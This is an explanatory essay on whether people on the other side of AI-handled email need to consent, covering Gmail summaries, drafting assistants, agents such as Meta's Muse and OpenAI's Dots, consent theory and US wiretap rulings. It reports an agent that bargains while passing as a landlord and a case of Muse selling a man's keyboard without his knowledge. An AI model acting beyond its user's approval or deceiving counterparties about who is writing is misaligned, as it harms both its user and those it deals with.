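# Consent to AI involvement when models act unseen in everyday services

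## Where does AI act between people without the other side knowing?

People increasingly use AI to handle part of their correspondence. It summarises their mail, suggests replies and, in its newest form, writes to strangers, fills in forms and negotiates prices. The people on the other side, such as the writer of a summarised email or the buyer of a used car that a program is selling for its owner, did not choose the software and often have no way of finding out that it is being used. Consent to AI involvement concerns whether anyone needs these people's permission, what they would be permitting, and how they could refuse.

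Such an exchange has three parties. The *user* is the person or organisation that turns on the AI and has it act on their behalf. The *provider* is the company that supplies the AI, such as Google or Meta. The *counterparty* is the person or business on the other side, who did not choose the AI.

The other side's exposure depends on what the AI does. A *mail filter* reads, sorts, ranks or summarises incoming messages for the user. A *drafting assistant* writes a message that a human sends under their own name. An *agent* contacts others, answers them or makes deals without a human approving each message. A single correspondence can involve all three.

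Ana's landlord has announced that her rent will go up by 8 percent in January. She emails him to ask him to drop the increase, explaining that her employer has cut her hours and that she would hate to move because her son's school is round the corner. The landlord's mail software summarises her email as "Tenant asks to cancel rent increase, reduced income" and places it below an electricity bill, and he reads only the summary.

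A few days later he opens the thread and finds a drafted reply. It politely turns Ana down and includes a kind sentence about her working hours. He changes one word and sends it. Ana receives an email from his address, signed with his name.

Ana writes back, and her landlord, by now tired of the matter, tells an AI agent to settle the rent at an increase of at least 5 percent and gives it access to their correspondence. The agent offers Ana 6 percent if she signs for two years, an offer that fits what she wrote about the school. They argue all evening, with the agent answering each message within a minute. Ana thinks she is bargaining with her landlord, but he is not taking part in the exchange.

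### Mail filters

Software has sorted mail for decades, and few people who send an email expect it to bypass the recipient's spam filter. More recently, language models, the kind of AI that produces text, have begun to process ordinary messages and write something for the user to read instead of the originals. Gmail is the largest service to do this. *Google takes first steps toward an AI product* (Munis, 2026) reported on 8 January that Google was building its Gemini 3 model further into Gmail, which has more than 3 billion users.

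Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* describes the features. When a user opens an email with dozens of replies, Gmail summarizes the conversation's key points. Paying subscribers can also ask questions about their whole inbox. In Google's example, a user asks which plumber quoted for the bathroom last year. The plumber wrote to a single customer, and the model now processes the quote to answer that customer's question. Another feature, AI Inbox, picks out the most important messages. It ranks senders by how often the user writes to them, whether they are in the user's contacts, and what relationships it infers from the messages' contents. The way Ana addresses her landlord could therefore affect how soon he sees her email.

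In 2025 Gmail's phone app began to show AI summaries automatically on long threads, where users had previously had to tap a button (Jacobs, *Gmail now shows AI-generated summaries by default on mobile*). By June 2026 the summaries had reached free accounts worldwide. Android Authority's *Gmail's AI summaries are live for everyone* (2026) reports that its writer, who lives in India, found them on a free account, though only on a few threads. Users can switch the summaries off, but the same switch disables other AI functions, including spoken reminders, which gives people a reason to keep the summaries on.

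The default setting depends on where the user lives. Google keeps these "smart features" off by default in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan. Google has told administrators that the features are on by default for organisations everywhere else. An administrator can change the default, and staff can then choose for themselves. The sender's location doesn't affect the setting, so if Ana lived in Berlin and her landlord in Chicago, the Chicago default would apply to her letter.

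Microsoft's Outlook has similar functions for customers whose plan includes its Copilot assistant, which can summarise a thread and mark incoming messages as more or less important. The sender sees no sign of this in either service, so to Ana, sending an email looks the same as it did ten years ago.

### Drafting assistants

A drafting assistant receives the same incoming message, and usually other data too. Gmail's Suggested Replies uses the conversation so far to draft an answer in the user's tone and style. In Google's example, an aunt asks whether she should bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering, and Gmail drafts a reply for her niece or nephew to adjust and approve. Another feature, Help Me Write, polishes an email or writes one from scratch, and Google planned to give it context from the user's other Google apps. Both features are free. Outlook's Copilot also turns a short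 instruction into a full message.

When a user approves an email drafted by AI, the recipient sees a message from someone they know. The user may have done anything from rewriting the draft for twenty minutes to approving it with a single tap, and the recipient cannot tell which. This is even harder to tell when the AI imitates the user's style, because a sudden change of tone is one of the few clues a recipient might notice.

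It is hard to say how much mail is now written this way. Google's figure of 3 billion counts everyone who uses Gmail, including those who don't let Gemini write for them.

### Agents

Google has used AI to telephone businesses since 2018, when it introduced Duplex, which rings restaurants and hairdressers to make bookings. In 2025 it added a similar service to its search engine in the United States. Users comparing dog groomers, for example, can have Google's AI ring them to ask about prices and available appointments. The calls open with an announcement that an automated system is speaking. Businesses are callable by default but can opt out in their Google listing settings.

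Agents that handle a person's affairs more generally reached the mass market in the autumn of 2026, when Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can send email, open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. A user can connect an email account and decide whether Muse may only read mail or also send it. Meta advertises results such as "selling a car for more" and lowering a bill. The buyer pays the extra money for the car, so part of what Meta offers is a better deal at the other party's expense. Muse also stores information about people other than the user. In one of Meta's examples, it recalls the dietary restrictions of a user's friends before sending them dinner invitations.

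OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, came out later the same month for subscribers on a $100 plan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that OpenAI opened it on 2 December to the $20 plan and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, describes how a Dot with access to an inbox can detect that a recent purchase has become cheaper and, once the user agrees, ask the shop to match the price. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promotes some uses that reach private individuals, such as helping to rearrange volunteers' shifts at an event or continuously looking for sales leads for a small business. Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version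 for large organisations.

Users approve every purchase a Dot makes, and Meta says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email. A user who approves each email is using Muse as a drafting assistant, but Muse becomes more of an agent as it needs fewer approvals, and Meta designed it so that users can drop some of them. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can grant permission in advance for a task, a service or a period of time, and that lower-risk tasks they have already authorised then go ahead. Meta's executives had a sensible reason for this, since people who must approve every small step begin to approve by reflex, and the check then protects nobody. But the same product can now be a drafting assistant at one time and an agent at another, and the person who receives a message has no way to know whether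 the user approved it before it was sent.

The checks can also fail. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse once agreed to sell a man's keyboard and answered the buyer from the man's own account without his knowledge. In an interview at the launch, Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, had conceded that nobody could promise there would never be a mistake. Reuters, in a report of the interview carried by TechCentral, noted that mistakes could harm people on the receiving end as well as users.

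What the other side sees varies more with agents than with the other arrangements. The keyboard buyer saw messages from a seller's account. A groomer who picks up Google's call hears an announcement. An online shop may see only a customer filling in a form. The entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukėnas inspected Muse's code and found that in one payment mode it controls a web browser and types card details into the shop's ordinary checkout page, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising. Shops have no widely used way to tell such a buyer from a person, or from a program copying their catalogue. Two plans might make agents easier to recognise. OpenAI intends to give Dots their own email addresses, so that a user can copy one into a thread about a meeting, where the other participants could presumably see it. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard for consumers'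 agents to deal directly with businesses' agents.

Meta has published the clearest adoption figures. On 21 October its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse and that a quarter of them used it daily, which would be about 2.5 million. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) adds that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from some weeks after the launch, when just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week. Regular users are therefore far fewer than the number who have set it up, though still numerous for such a new product. *Meta expands Muse to the U.K.* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 24 November that Muse had reached the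 UK. These figures leave out the people and businesses Muse deals with for its users, but because shopping is the most common use, the typical counterparty so far is probably a shop and not a tenant like Ana.

### Disclosure and consent

Two remedies are often proposed in debates about these products, and people often confuse them. *Disclosure* means telling the other party that AI is involved. *Consent* is permission that makes an act acceptable when it would otherwise wrong the person giving permission.

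Suppose the landlord's agent signs its messages as an AI assistant. Ana then knows she is dealing with an AI, but nobody has asked whether she accepts that, and the agent can continue even if she objects. To get her consent, the landlord would have to ask whether his software may negotiate with her, and take over himself if she refuses. Google's phone calls fall between disclosure and consent. The announcement tells the groomer that an AI is calling, and the groomer can hang up. Businesses can also opt out of future calls, but Google doesn't ask permission before the first one.

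Consent depends on disclosure, since Ana cannot permit something she does not know about. Disclosure can also be useful even if she never gives permission. Once she knows that an agent is answering, she might choose not to mention the school, or she might call instead. EU law already requires disclosure in some situations like this.

The law usually combines notice with consent, allowing a practice once a person has been informed and has agreed or not objected. This regulatory model, known as *notice and consent*, grew out of worries about computerised records. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, which proposed a code of fair information practices. Under the code, no organisation could keep a system of personal records whose existence was secret. People had to be able to find out what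 a record contained and how the organisation used it, and to stop the organisation from using their information for a new purpose without their consent. Congress built much of this into the Privacy Act of 1974, which binds federal agencies, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued similar international guidelines in 1980.

The notice-and-choice model of consent took its familiar form with the web. In a 1998 report to Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission listed notice and choice among the core principles of online privacy, and American websites came to rely on a posted privacy policy and some way to opt out. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, has stricter rules for consent. It requires a clear affirmative act, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. Consent is only one of several legal grounds on which a company may process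 personal data under the regulation.

Gmail's settings follow this model. In the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, Google relies on the account holder's consent to personalise the service with smart features, and the account holder can withdraw it by switching them off. The consent covers the content of the account, including mail from other people. Google gives the example of a flight confirmation that Gmail turns into a summary card. When the landlord consents, he agrees to the processing of Ana's letter along with his own mail.

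## What would the other side be consenting to?

The landlord needs Ana's agreement before he lets AI handle their correspondence only if the AI does something to her that she has a right to refuse. In that case, there is also the question of what would make her consent valid.

### The conditions of valid consent

The standard account of consent comes from medicine. In 1986 the American bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argued that informed consent rests on autonomous choice. According to *“The angel of the house” in the realm of ART*, an article on egg donation, they held that a person chooses autonomously when she acts intentionally, with understanding and free of controlling influences. Bioethicists have turned this into checklists. The one in *Informed Consent*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, requires that the person be competent and decide voluntarily, receive and understand the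 material information, and then decide and authorise the plan.

Suppose the landlord had written, "I use an AI assistant for my correspondence, is that all right?" and Ana had answered, "Sure." She is a competent adult, and saying "sure" is an act of authorisation, but the other conditions for consent are harder to meet.

It is hard to say which facts the landlord should tell the tenant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three legal standards for what doctors must disclose: what the profession customarily discloses, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and what the particular patient would find pertinent. Landlords have no custom of explaining their software, so the professional standard doesn't help here. A reasonable tenant would surely want to know that a program will bargain with her and has her earlier letters. A particular tenant might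 also care which company runs it.

Understanding raises a deeper problem. O'Neill (2001) points out in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that people always consent to something under a description, and that their consent does not extend to its consequences or finer details. Ana's consent to "an AI assistant for my correspondence" does not cover an agent that uses her remark about her son's school to offer her a two-year lease. O'Neill concludes that we consent to rather little in the required way, so consent can justify rather little.

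The landlord also has power over the tenant's home. The Stanford entry discusses a patient whose own doctor asks her to join a study and who worries that her care will suffer if she declines. Many ethicists doubt that she agrees voluntarily, even if the doctor never hinted that it would. A tenant answering her landlord is in a similar but milder position.

These are standards for surgery and drug trials, and even medicine relaxes them. American regulations waive the information requirement for some research that carries no more than minimal risk. Summarising an email doesn't require a signed form. But how far to relax the standards depends on what Ana could lose, which the checklist doesn't cover.

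### Which claims does Ana have?

Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (2007), treat consent as a way of waiving particular rights and prohibitions in a controlled and specific manner. A patient who agrees to a blood test waives only her claim against this nurse putting a needle in this arm. *The Scope of Consent* describes the effect as removing a reason that someone else had for holding back. If the other person had no such reason, consent has no effect.

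The Stanford entry illustrates this with two examinations for cancer. A doctor who examines a man's testicles without his permission commits a serious wrong, but one who looks closely at a mole on his cheek from across the desk may not wrong him at all. Ana's letter could be like either case, so her possible claims are best considered one at a time.

Her strongest claim is that nobody should deceive her about whom she is dealing with. The agent that bargains in the landlord's name violates it. The drafting assistant barely does, because the landlord read the reply, changed a word and sent it. The refusal is his, even if a model wrote the kind sentence about her working hours. A mail filter doesn't violate it at all, since it writes nothing to her.

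Ana's claim to control where her words go is weaker than many people assume. Someone who receives a letter may show it to his wife or accountant without asking the sender. O'Neill's point about descriptions shows that Ana, in writing to her landlord, did not agree to let a technology company's model process the details of her family life, but it doesn't show that anyone needed her agreement. Her agreement was needed only if she had a claim to begin with, and the most plausible one is the narrow claim that people who learn something private from her should use it only for the purpose she had in telling them. All three arrangements bear on this claim, because a model processes the letter in each. The agent also uses her words against her, though a landlord bargaining in person could have done the same.

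Ana can also complain about the time she lost, though she has no general right that people not write to her. People normally hold back because writing takes up their own time too, and an agent removes that restraint. She argued all evening, while the landlord spent only as long as it takes to type one instruction. Her complaint is modest because she could have stopped at any point. A receptionist whose job is to answer every call would have a stronger one. Mail filters take none of the sender's time, and a drafting assistant takes little of the recipient's as long as a person has to approve each message.

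The last claim is that nobody should hold Ana to a deal she misunderstood. If she signs for two years at a 6 percent increase, she has understood the rent and the term, and her mistake is about the other side. Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* that under European law the usual grounds for undoing an agreement, such as mistake, fraud and duress, still apply when software makes the deal. The software's user must honour only what he authorised. The landlord authorised any increase of at least 5 percent, a limit Ana cannot see, so 6 percent binds him. If the agent had agreed to 4 percent, the deal might have bound nobody, unless a court held that the agent had appeared to have the authority.

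A request for consent to "AI" would therefore be far too vague. Ana would waive at most a narrow claim about the use of private information if she consented to a mail filter. Consenting to an agent that poses as her landlord would mean waiving much more, including a claim she could waive only by learning the truth, which would end the deception.

### The person who would have said no

Suppose Ana's upstairs neighbour, Marek, has received the same notice of a rent increase. He would never knowingly discuss his debts with a machine, but when the agent writes to him from the landlord's account, he explains them and signs. Did he consent to any of this?

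Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, argues that people do not consent to something if they are deceived about a feature of it that is a *deal-breaker* for them. The paper is about people who lie to get someone into bed, but Dougherty builds the argument from everyday cases. In one, someone lets you dye their hair chestnut, and you use pink dye. In another, Aisha asks to bring her dog into the flat of a person who loathes Chihuahuas. She says it is a Great Dane, gets the key and brings a Chihuahua. The owner agreed to let in a dog, but not that one. A feature is a deal-breaker if the person would be unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead given that feature. A feature the person would merely dislike does not count.

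The principle behind these cases is Dougherty's Intentions Thesis, which holds that we waive exactly the rights we intend to waive. Intentions have unspoken limits. Someone who sets out to buy a puppy doesn't intend to buy a rabid one, even if rabies never crosses her mind. Marek's willingness to talk had a similar limit. Dougherty also rejects any official ranking of important and trivial features, because it is up to each person what matters to her. So the landlord can't reply that a sensible tenant wouldn't care who types the messages.

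If Aisha lies in case the owner objects to Chihuahuas, and he does, she cannot claim his permission, even if she didn't know his views. Likewise, a landlord who hides his agent because some tenants might object cannot claim the permission of any tenant who would have objected. How badly the landlord wrongs them is a separate question. For Dougherty, it depends on how much the right matters to us, and he accepts that rights over our sex lives matter more than rights over our lawns. Marek's right over his evening is closer to a right over a lawn, but his rights concerning his debts may matter more.

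But the landlord may never have thought about it. Dougherty considers Candace, who stores a pair of antique skis in Courtney's basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused had she known. Dougherty accepts the odd result that Courtney did not validly consent, and adds that Candace's ignorance fully excuses her. He also suggests that people who place very unusual conditions on their consent, such as a man who will sleep only with Pisceans, may have to announce them. Surveys and experiments with AI-written messages can help show whether refusing to deal with machines is that unusual.

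Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, think this account is too demanding. If any unknown deal-breaker invalidates consent, people have a duty to look for them. A couple about to sleep together after a first date would need at least an hour to go through the possibilities. A landlord would have to ask his tenants about summaries, grammar checkers and the location of the servers, though the list could presumably be shorter because the stakes are lower. Bromwich and Millum also argue that the account confuses invalid consent with regret. Their character Riya disapproves of adultery but knowingly sleeps with a married man, which she would not have done had she known how bad she would feel. Her decision was poor, but her consent was valid. The same is true of a tenant who knowingly bargains with an AI agent and finds the experience hollow.

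An anonymous referee gave them an objection that seems to me especially awkward here.

A person may refuse after learning one fact but agree after learning a few more. Marek would have walked away if he had learned only that he was writing to a machine. If he had also learned that the landlord in person would have insisted on the full 8 percent, he might well have stayed. Dougherty's account gives no clear reason why the first fact should settle whether Marek consented and the second should not.

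Other critics reject the all-or-nothing verdict. *Not What I Agreed To* lists deceptions, from lies about identity down to lies about taste, and observes that many people would still call sex consensual when it involved one of the milder lies. *Consent and Deception* defends grading deceptions this way outside sex as well.

Bromwich and Millum agree with Dougherty's conclusion about lies but give a different reason for it. They separate what the person asking must disclose from what the person agreeing must understand. A lie invalidates consent because it lets the liar control the decision, but a gap in someone's knowledge doesn't always invalidate it. This reasoning fits Marek's case better than Dougherty's does. A message sent from the landlord's account and signed with his name leads Marek to think the landlord wrote it, which steers his decision to reply. A silent mail filter doesn't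 steer anyone's decision, even if Marek would have hated it just as much.

### Silence and "everyone knows"

Defenders of these products can answer that everyone knows software processes email, so people who send it accept this. What people generally know does affect whether they are deceived. Dougherty imagines a bar where nobody ever tells the truth and the regulars believe nothing they hear. Similarly, if every tenant came to assume that AI agents write landlords' messages, those messages would mislead no one. But Dougherty argues that even a common fraud isn't consensual if it still deceives people.

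Political philosophers have asked for centuries whether silence amounts to consent, because few citizens ever expressly agree to their government. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, starts with a board meeting where the chairman announces that next week's meeting will move to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none. The members have consented, and their consent is *tacit* only in that they gave it by keeping quiet.

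Simmons sets five conditions for reading silence in this way:

1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
2. She has a reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do so.
3. She can tell when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for her.

A chairman who asked dissenters to lop off an arm at the elbow would fail the last two.

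Ana's email fails earlier than that, because nothing tells her that pressing "send" answers a question. Nobody has invited objections, so there is no set period for making them. It is less clear whether she could object easily and without serious consequences. She could telephone her landlord instead, and Simmons does not count mere nervousness about speaking up as a serious consequence. But avoiding every mail filter would mean giving up email. Teaching notes from Pomona College raise the same difficulty for John Locke's view that travelling on a country's roads is a way of consenting to its government. Travellers are just using the roads, and they have no reasonable way to withhold their consent.

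Even if Ana's silence counted as consent, "software processes email" would be too loose a description of what she had accepted. Knowing about spam filters does not amount to agreeing that a one-line summary may replace her letter. O'Neill warns that consent inferred from inaction soon covers everything a person fails to protest against, when she may only have failed to notice or been afraid to object.

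This could change if the landlord's emails ended with the line "An AI assistant reads and answers messages sent to this address." Ana would then resemble a visitor to a park with its rules posted at the gate, an example that Joseph Raz used against Simmons. The visitor comes to enjoy the park and does not intend to take on obligations. Under Raz's own definition, reported in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, a person like this still consents if she believes that her behaviour will change what others may or must do, that it will do so because she acts in that belief, and that observers will understand it that way. Ana could meet this test by replying if she had read the notice and took a reply to be a form of permission. Without a notice, she fails Raz's test as well.

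Simmons helps explain why the "everyone knows" argument is still somewhat persuasive. Some acts imply consent in a loose sense without being consent. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's calls, perhaps because he benefits from the arrangement and it would be unfair to refuse. Ana presumably has a spam filter of her own, so it would be unfair of her to object to her landlord's. This is a good argument for spam filters, but it covers only practices that also benefit her, and an agent bargaining against her does not.

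Another loose sense is *hypothetical consent*, meaning that Ana would have agreed if someone had asked. Doctors rely on something like it when they treat an unconscious patient. According to the Stanford entry, this is defensible if it means that the patient would have agreed if able, given that most people would and nothing suggests that she is different. But the doctor can't ask the patient, while someone could ask Ana, who is awake and answering emails. The argument also fails in the very case where someone needs it, because Marek would have refused.

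The Stanford entry mentions a more candid defence of opt-out policies for organ donation, one that doesn't depend on the dead having agreed. It weighs the great benefit to recipients against the much smaller harm to the dead. One could defend mail filters in the same way, since they keep people from being overwhelmed by mail and usually do the sender little harm.

### The secretary

A simpler reply is that people already get help with their communication, usually without asking the other person's permission. Managers have long employed secretaries to open their post, summarise it and draft the answers. Interpreters hear everything that two strangers say to each other, and spell-checkers correct letters of condolence. A correspondent who insisted on being asked about such help would seem rather self-important.

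*Consent in Clinical Research* argues that medical researchers clearly need consent if the treatment would otherwise infringe a right. If a human secretary infringes no right of Ana's by summarising her letter, it is hard to see how a program would by producing the same summary. The landlord is entitled to decide how he handles his post. Asking for consent would also expose people who have good reasons for using these tools. A dyslexic tenant who drafts with AI would have to explain herself to everyone she writes to, as would an immigrant who relies on machine translation. And if everybody asked, people would soon agree without reading, as they do with cookie banners.

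So the case for consent has to rest on some difference between the software and the secretary. The most obvious difference is scale, which supports the case less than it seems to. If one summary wrongs nobody, a billion summaries do not wrong each sender a little. Scale can harm society as a whole, but no individual's consent could permit that harm. Scale also makes valid consent harder to get. O'Neill says the size and complexity of genetic databases defeat people's best efforts to grasp what is at stake. Scale does strengthen an individual's complaint about agents, because an agent can pester far more people in a day than a secretary can.

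The provider's copy of the letter is a more serious difference. Storage alone isn't new, since email companies held people's letters long before they had language models, and secretaries remember letters too. The more important issue is whose purposes the copy serves. A provider that processes Ana's letter only to help her landlord is in much the same position as his secretary. One that kept it to train a model, or to build up a picture of her, would be using her words for its own purposes. Hugging Face's *I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025) gives the example of an actor who records an audiobook and whose voice a model could later use for political endorsements. The actor at least agreed to something, whereas Ana has no dealings with the provider at all. An article from the IEEE Computer Society describes the same predicament with smart devices as the "Internet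 of other people's things".

People also expect someone to read what they write. A secretary who sorted the mail would at least know that Ana's employer cut her hours, but with a mail filter, perhaps nobody does. That is a real loss, but it is hard to turn into a right, since her landlord could have thrown the letter away unopened. She has a fair complaint only if he leads her to believe he has read it when he hasn't, and the sympathetic sentence in the drafted reply comes close to doing that.

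A secretary can refuse a nasty instruction and explain afterwards what she did. Software bears no liability, and Rida stresses that claims always go to people or companies. This difference in accountability matters little for a drafted email, because the landlord adopts every word by sending it, but more when an agent exceeds its instructions. Rida notes that the user then has recourse against the company that supplied the tool, but that does not give Ana the lease she thought she had.

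The comparison also counts partly against the sceptic. A secretary who rang Ana posing as the landlord and haggled over the rent all evening would wrong her, and nobody would defend that as ordinary office practice. People who negotiate for others normally say so. By this comparison, the mail filter and most drafting are acceptable, but the agent in Ana's story is not, because it passes for someone else.

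Offices also gave senders a way to object. By custom, a secretary left an envelope marked "Personal" for the manager to open. The sender could use this custom without knowing how the office worked. *Contentment is not consent* (2026), an article on the liberty of disabled people, makes the related point that an objection can carry weight even when the person making it can't give valid consent. Even if Ana knows too little about her landlord's software to agree to it, she knows enough to say no. She has no equally familiar custom for objecting to a mail filter.

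## May someone else's AI read and sort what you send them?

Software processed every word of Ana's email before her landlord could open it, as it would have twenty years ago. That processing alone can't give her a legal right to object. If she has one, it might depend on when the processing happens, which company does it, or what that company may do with the text afterwards.

### From "send" to the landlord's screen

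A spam filter starts checking a message before it arrives. When Ana's email provider contacts the landlord's, the landlord's server looks up the reputation of the sending machine and checks digital signatures to see whether the message comes from the address it shows. A classifier, a program trained on huge numbers of earlier messages, then scores the email on its text, links and attachments. If the score is bad, the server refuses the email or puts it in the spam folder. Otherwise the email goes to the inbox, and the landlord reads exactly what Ana wrote. His provider keeps the message in his mailbox, along with some data about the sender, and if he clicks "report spam", Ana's email can help train the filter.

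A language-model assistant may then rank the message on arrival, or do nothing until the landlord opens the thread or asks a question about his inbox. The software gathers the text of the thread, adds passages from other emails if the question requires them, and combines all this with an instruction such as "summarise the key points". In services like Gmail, the software sends this to a model in the provider's data centre. The model generates new text, which appears above Ana's email or in a to-do list. The landlord can still open the original with one tap, but he has less reason to read it.

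It is harder to know what the provider keeps. The email stays in the mailbox as before, but the provider may also store the summary, a log of the request and an index for searching the mailbox. Agents such as Muse also keep notes about people for later tasks. The company's terms with the landlord largely determine how long it keeps all this and what else it may do with it. Some phones run a small model on the device, in which case no copy needs to reach the company.

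Both programs process the whole email, but the spam filter only decides where it goes, while the assistant produces a substitute for it.

AI note-takers do something similar with speech. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* explains that the host of a video meeting usually turns the tool on, and it starts once people have joined. Other participants may see a notice, depending on the platform. Some systems let everyone pause the transcription, while others leave the settings to the host. Most of the recent American rulings concern speech, so they apply to Ana's email only by analogy.

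### Whose agreement counts in the United States

American law treats this as a wiretapping question. The federal Wiretap Act, which Congress extended to email in 1986, prohibits intercepting the content of a communication unless one of the parties has agreed. States can be stricter. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* explains that one-party states require only one participant's consent to record a conversation, while all-party states require everyone's. California, where many of the companies are based, is an all-party state.

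Under the federal rule, the provider doesn't need Ana's consent to read her correspondence with her landlord. The landlord is a party to it, so his consent is enough. In California, the provider might need Ana's consent too.

One-party consent does not, however, protect someone who intercepts a communication in order to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that a California court used this exception in two online advertising cases to override one party's consent. Plaintiffs now use it against AI companies, arguing that the companies' breaches of California law are themselves the wrong that cancels the user's consent. Taken far enough, this argument would turn the one-party rule into an all-party rule wherever state law is strict. Courts have usually resisted that by requiring a wrong separate from the interception itself.

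Which law applies also depends on when the program reads the message. The federal appeals court for the western states held in 2002 that a company intercepts an electronic message only if it acquires the message during transmission. Once an email has arrived, a different statute, the Stored Communications Act, lets the recipient authorise access. Ana would have no reason to care whether a program ranks her email on arrival or summarises it when her landlord opens the thread, but ranking it on arrival carries a greater risk of a wiretap claim.

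### The Gmail cases

Long before Gemini, Google chose advertisements by looking for keywords in Gmail messages, including messages from people who had no Gmail account. Some of these non-users sued together with Gmail users, and *Angry email users can take Google to court for keyword scanning* (Robertson, 2013) reported that Judge Lucy Koh had allowed the case to go ahead.

Google's lawyers argued that people who email Gmail users implicitly consent to having their messages scanned, just as someone who writes to a business colleague cannot be surprised if the colleague's assistant opens the letter. Judge Koh rejected this comparison, at least for scanning that served advertising. She reasoned that if merely emailing a Gmail user meant accepting interception for any purpose, little would be left of the rule against interception.

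Google also relied on an exception for what a provider does in the ordinary course of its business. Koh read the exception narrowly, as covering only interception that helps deliver email or is incidental to delivering it. Scanning email to choose advertisements did not pass that test, though a spam filter should pass it easily.

The senders had defeated the argument that everyone knew about the scanning and had therefore implicitly consented to it, but in 2014 Koh refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class. Some of them might have learned about the scanning from news reports or Google's own pages and carried on emailing, so a court would have had to examine each person's consent separately. The senders therefore lost much of the benefit of their earlier win, because few people will sue a company on their own over an email.

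The senders tried again in 2015, when Daniel Matera, who had no Gmail account, brought *Matera v. Google*. Koh again declined to treat advertising scans as ordinary business. The parties' first settlement would have stopped Google from scanning messages for advertising before they reached the inbox, but left open what it could do with them later. Koh rejected it in March 2017, partly because the notice to the class didn't explain clearly what Google would go on doing with their mail. That June Google announced it would stop using the content of Gmail to personalise advertisements, and Koh approved a revised settlement in 2018. The class members received no money, and Google could continue to scan for spam and malware.

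So these cases never decided whether a sender consents. They did produce a workable distinction between processing needed to deliver the mail, which doesn't require the sender's permission, and processing for the provider's own business, which might. An AI summary is hard to classify this way because it isn't part of delivery but does serve the recipient.

In a newer ruling, a judge read the exception broadly enough to allow it. Inside Class Actions, a blog by defence lawyers, describes *Lisota v. Heartland*, a 2026 case about a dental company whose phone service analysed calls with AI. The judge considered the analysis part of the service because it was critical to how the supplier sold the product, and held that using call data to improve the AI was at least incidental to providing the service. By that reasoning, a company could widen the exception just by adding features and advertising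 them. Koh's reading avoids this problem, though it may be too strict for features that recipients really want.

### Is a company that could use the data already eavesdropping?

Misael Ambriz sued Google after calling Verizon's customer service, which used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI to transcribe and analyse customers' calls. In June 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed his claim but allowed him to amend it (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*). According to Top Class Actions (2025), the judge dismissed the claim because of an exemption in the state's wiretapping law. The suit also covered calls to Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot by the next ruling, in February 2025, when the judge let it proceed.

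These cases are difficult because a party to a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it, so courts must decide whether the AI's supplier is a third party. If Verizon had recorded its call with Ambriz on a tape recorder, the recorder's manufacturer would not have been listening in, and Google said its software was the same kind of tool. National Law Review uses Ambriz's case to explain the two tests that Californian courts apply. Under the *extension* test, a supplier that merely captures and stores data for its customer to analyse counts as part of the customer, not as a third party. Under the *capability* test, a supplier is a third party if it could use the data for its own benefit, whether or not it does.

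The judge applied the capability test. Google argued that it trained its models on the calls only if its business customers agreed, but the judge considered this irrelevant, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Google's terms of service reserved a right to use the data on that condition, and the judge found that "it would be illogical for Google to grant itself the conditional right" to do something it was incapable of doing. The customer's agreement would come from Verizon, without the caller's involvement.

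There are good reasons for the capability test. A caller cannot see what happens inside Google, so if he had to show at the outset how it used his words, he could almost never sue. California's statute also has separate provisions for learning the contents of a communication without consent and for using them, so requiring proof of use for every claim would make part of the statute redundant. But nearly any company that stores data on its own servers could use it for something. Taken literally, the test would classify most cloud suppliers as eavesdroppers and leave them little reason to promise to limit how they use the data.

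A better test would be what the supplier has bound itself to do. The comparison with the landlord's secretary holds if the supplier's contract forbids any use of Ana's email except to help him, even if the company's engineers could copy the text. It fails if the supplier has reserved the right to train on the email, whether or not it has done so yet. The judge in Ambriz's case came close to this test by relying on Google's terms.

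Other judges have sided with plaintiffs at this early stage. In its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Eliza Taylor continue her case against ConverseNow, another AI supplier. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that in November 2025 a judge in San Diego refused to dismiss a similar claim against Invoca. But anyone suing in a federal court must also show a concrete injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) argues that, because of this requirement, an appeals court's ruling in *Popa*, a case about tracking website visitors, has undermined the capability test. The court held that routine tracking doesn't injure anyone unless it gathers embarrassing, invasive or otherwise private information, and a mere ability to misuse data seems even less likely to count as an injury.

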